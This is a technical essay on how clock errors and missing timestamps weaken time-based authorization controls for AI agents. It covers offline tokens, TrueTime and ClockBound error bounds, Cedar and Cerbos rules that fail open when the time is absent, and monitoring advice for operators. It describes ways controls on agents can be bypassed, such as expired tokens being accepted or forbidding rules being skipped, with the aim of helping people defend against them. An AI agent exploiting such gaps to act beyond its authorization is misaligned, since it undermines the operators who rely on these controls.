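Suppose a student's token runs from noon on 1 June to noon on 6 June. The student uses it immediately, and the instrument runs for 24 hours before somebody switches it off. On 10 July the student switches it on again. The instrument's earliest possible time is still about noon on 2 June, so it accepts the token, which expired over a month ago. But the student has only about 96 hours of running time left. If a second student presents a token issued on 9 July, the earliest possible time moves to that date and the instrument refuses the old token.

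A token can therefore still work long after it expires, but only for a limited total time. A clock that restarts from the same date after every power cut is worse, because it might never reach the token's expiry date.

The design can't check a token's start date because it has no latest possible time. Any start date might already have passed, so a token meant for next year would work today. A false date in the future would make the instrument refuse valid tokens, and the error would persist because the earliest possible time never moves back. Amsüss recommends taking dates only from the server that issues the tokens or from the build date of trusted firmware. The draft rules out GPS because forging its signals has become cheap.

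Amsüss last revised the draft in October 2024, and it has expired without becoming a standard. It also applies only where neither the device nor the person using it has a network connection. Most agents need a connection to reach their model, so a service they use can normally get the time from a server or check with the issuer whether a token is still active. If it can't do either, refusing the token seems the better default, because a delayed task usually does less harm than an unauthorised action.

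Amsüss noted that some actions may need more certainty about the time than others, and left open whether the token or the application should decide when an uncertain time is good enough. A service could accept a doubtful token from an agent that wants to read a file, but refuse it when the agent wants to delete one.

### Clocks that report their own error

Between a clock that gives one exact time and a device that knows only the earliest possible time, there are clocks that give both an earliest and a latest possible time. An expiry check then has three possible results:

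- the credential is valid if latest < expiry
- the credential has expired if earliest ≥ expiry
- otherwise, the clock can't settle the question

A strict service accepts only the first group, and a lenient one also accepts the third. Amsüss's instrument is lenient and has no latest possible time. A strict service without one would refuse everything. A strict service lifts a restriction only when the earliest possible time has reached the end date.

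Google developed a clock of this kind, TrueTime, for its Spanner database. *Beyond TrueTime* describes how Spanner uses it to put transactions in the right order. Spanner stamps a change with the latest possible time, then hides the change until the earliest possible time has passed that stamp. If the clock reads 12:00:00.000 and may be wrong by four milliseconds either way, the stamp is 12:00:00.004. The change stays hidden until just after the clock reads 12:00:00.008, when the earliest possible time passes the stamp. A log of agents' actions could use the same method to show that an approval came before a payment.

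AWS's *ClockBound* is open-source software that gives other programs such an interval. For a computer that uses NTP, the largest possible error is

error bound = |local offset| + root dispersion + root delay / 2

The local offset is the correction the computer still has to make to its clock. Root dispersion is the drift that has built up at each server between the computer and the reference clock, and root delay is the total network delay along that path. With an offset of 2 milliseconds, a dispersion of 5 and a delay of 40, the bound is 2 + 5 + 40/2 = 27 milliseconds.

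The bound accounts for delayed messages. In the earlier example, a reply held back for 900 milliseconds moved the clock by 450 milliseconds, but the measured delay also added 490 milliseconds to the bound, so the true time was still within the interval.

*Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) reports that the error bound on AWS's own machines is typically about 80 microseconds with NTP and 20 with a hardware clock. According to AWS's *Compare timestamps for your Linux instances*, chrony underestimates the error when it is connected directly to the hardware clock, so in that setup the bound has to come from another program.

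Few controls on agents need microsecond accuracy, so ClockBound is more useful to them for reporting whether the clock is synchronised or running freely without a time source. A service could stop accepting tokens for dangerous actions when its clock has run freely for too long. According to ClockBound's *clock-bound-d 2.0.3*, the program also makes chrony resynchronise when a virtual machine's clock device reports a disruption. This could shorten the time a restored machine has an old date, if the host reports the restore.

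An error bound is valid only if the reference clock is right, so AWS specifies a trusted time service. When the Navy's time servers gave the wrong year in 2012, a computer following them would have measured a small offset and an ordinary delay. Its error interval would probably have been less than a second wide, and the true time would have been outside it.

Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* describes a system where this could happen more easily. Google's own Spanner service checks its time against GPS receivers and atomic clocks. In Spanner Omni, which customers run on their own machines, one server's local clock sets the time for all the others, which is enough to keep transactions in order. But if that clock were ten minutes slow, every machine would report a narrow range of possible times that was also ten minutes slow. An expiry check that used this range would accept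 credentials that had expired within the last ten minutes, and the narrow range would give no sign of the error.

### When a rule doesn't receive the time

A control can also fail because the program that applies it never receives the current time. This can happen with Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing access rules separately from an application's code. AWS uses Cedar in its service for checking agents' tool calls. Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024), the proposal for adding dates to the language, explains that Cedar has no clock. The application has to send the current time with each request.

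A Cedar rule either permits or forbids an action. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permitting rule is true and no forbidding rule is true (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). It ignores any rule that causes an error, according to its security documentation. A rule that needs the current time causes an error if the application hasn't sent the time.

The effect depends on the kind of rule. Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from publishing changes to its website before 9:00 on Monday. It can write this in two ways:

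| Rules | Sunday, with the time supplied | Sunday, with the time missing |
|---|---|---|
| Permit publishing from Monday at 9:00 | Refused | Refused |
| Permit publishing; forbid it until Monday at 9:00 | Refused | Allowed |

In the first version, Cedar skips the only rule that could have allowed the request, so the control fails closed. In the second, it skips the rule that forbids the request but still applies the rule that permits it, because that rule doesn't mention the time, so the control fails open. The two versions give the same answer whenever the time is present, so a test that always supplies the time won't reveal the difference.

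One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) showed this kind of failure with a different missing value. A rule forbade connections to an administrator's system unless they came through a special network. For connections from outside that network, the application left out the network value instead of setting it to false, so Cedar skipped the rule and allowed them. Cedar 4.11.0's code still treats a rule with an error as not satisfied.

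Cedar returns a list of errors along with its decision, so the failure isn't completely silent, but an application that reads only "Allow" will miss them. Cedar's mathematical verification doesn't rule out the failure either. Cutler and colleagues proved that Cedar denies a request whenever a forbidding rule evaluates to true, but a rule that stops with an error never evaluates to true.

Developers have several remedies:

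- They can write a schema, a description of the data each request must contain, and make the time compulsory. Cedar can then check the rules in advance, but this prevents errors only if the requests really match the schema.
- They can make the forbidding rule test whether the time is present, and forbid the action if it isn't.
- They can have the application treat any "Allow" that comes with an error as a refusal.

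None of these detects a time that is present but wrong.

Some products built on Cedar handle the problem for their customers. *時間型政策支援*, AWS's Chinese-language guide to time-based rules, explains that the AWS service supplies the current time itself. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, supplies the current hour and refuses the tool call if a rule causes an error. However, an optional setting allows the call when the developer's own code for adding data to a request fails. With that setting on, a control that relies on this code for the date could fail open again.

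In Cerbos, a separate product for access rules, a denying rule that causes an error fails open in versions before 0.55 and fails closed from that version on, according to Cerbos' *Conditions*. Cerbos can measure the time since an event with its own server's clock, so it doesn't rely on the application to send the current time, but the result depends on that clock being right.

### What operators should monitor

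For Spanner Omni, Google Cloud asks operators to monitor three measurements:

- **Whether TrueTime is available.** Operators should set an alert for any interruption, because the database will probably be unavailable too.
- **Violations of the clock's expected behaviour.** Operators should look for the cause, such as a virtual machine that somebody suspended or moved while it was running, or a hardware counter running at the wrong rate.
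- **The width of the time interval.** Operators should watch this because a wide interval makes transactions slower.

These measurements suit a database, which needs its machines to agree on the time. They don't compare the main server with an outside clock, so they could all look normal while every machine had the wrong date. General advice on NTP covers part of this gap. Reilly and colleagues recommend using at least four diverse time sources, and Malhotra and colleagues advise watching for suspicious restarts of ntpd.

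Operators should also monitor errors in the rules. Cerbos version 0.54 logs every such error so that operators can fix the rules before the change in version 0.55. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a mode that logs what a new rule would decide without enforcing it. Operators could use this mode to find rules that refuse too much or too little, but a rule that passes a test with the correct time may still fail when the clock is wrong.

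To detect a verifier's slow clock, an operator has to compare it with a clock that has a different source. An alarm set at a 30-second difference would be far above NTP's usual errors and would catch any constant error that extends the life of a five-minute token by more than a tenth. The operator can also test the control by regularly presenting a harmless token that expired slightly longer ago than the leeway allows. If the service accepts the token, the test raises an alarm about a failure that users would have no reason to report.
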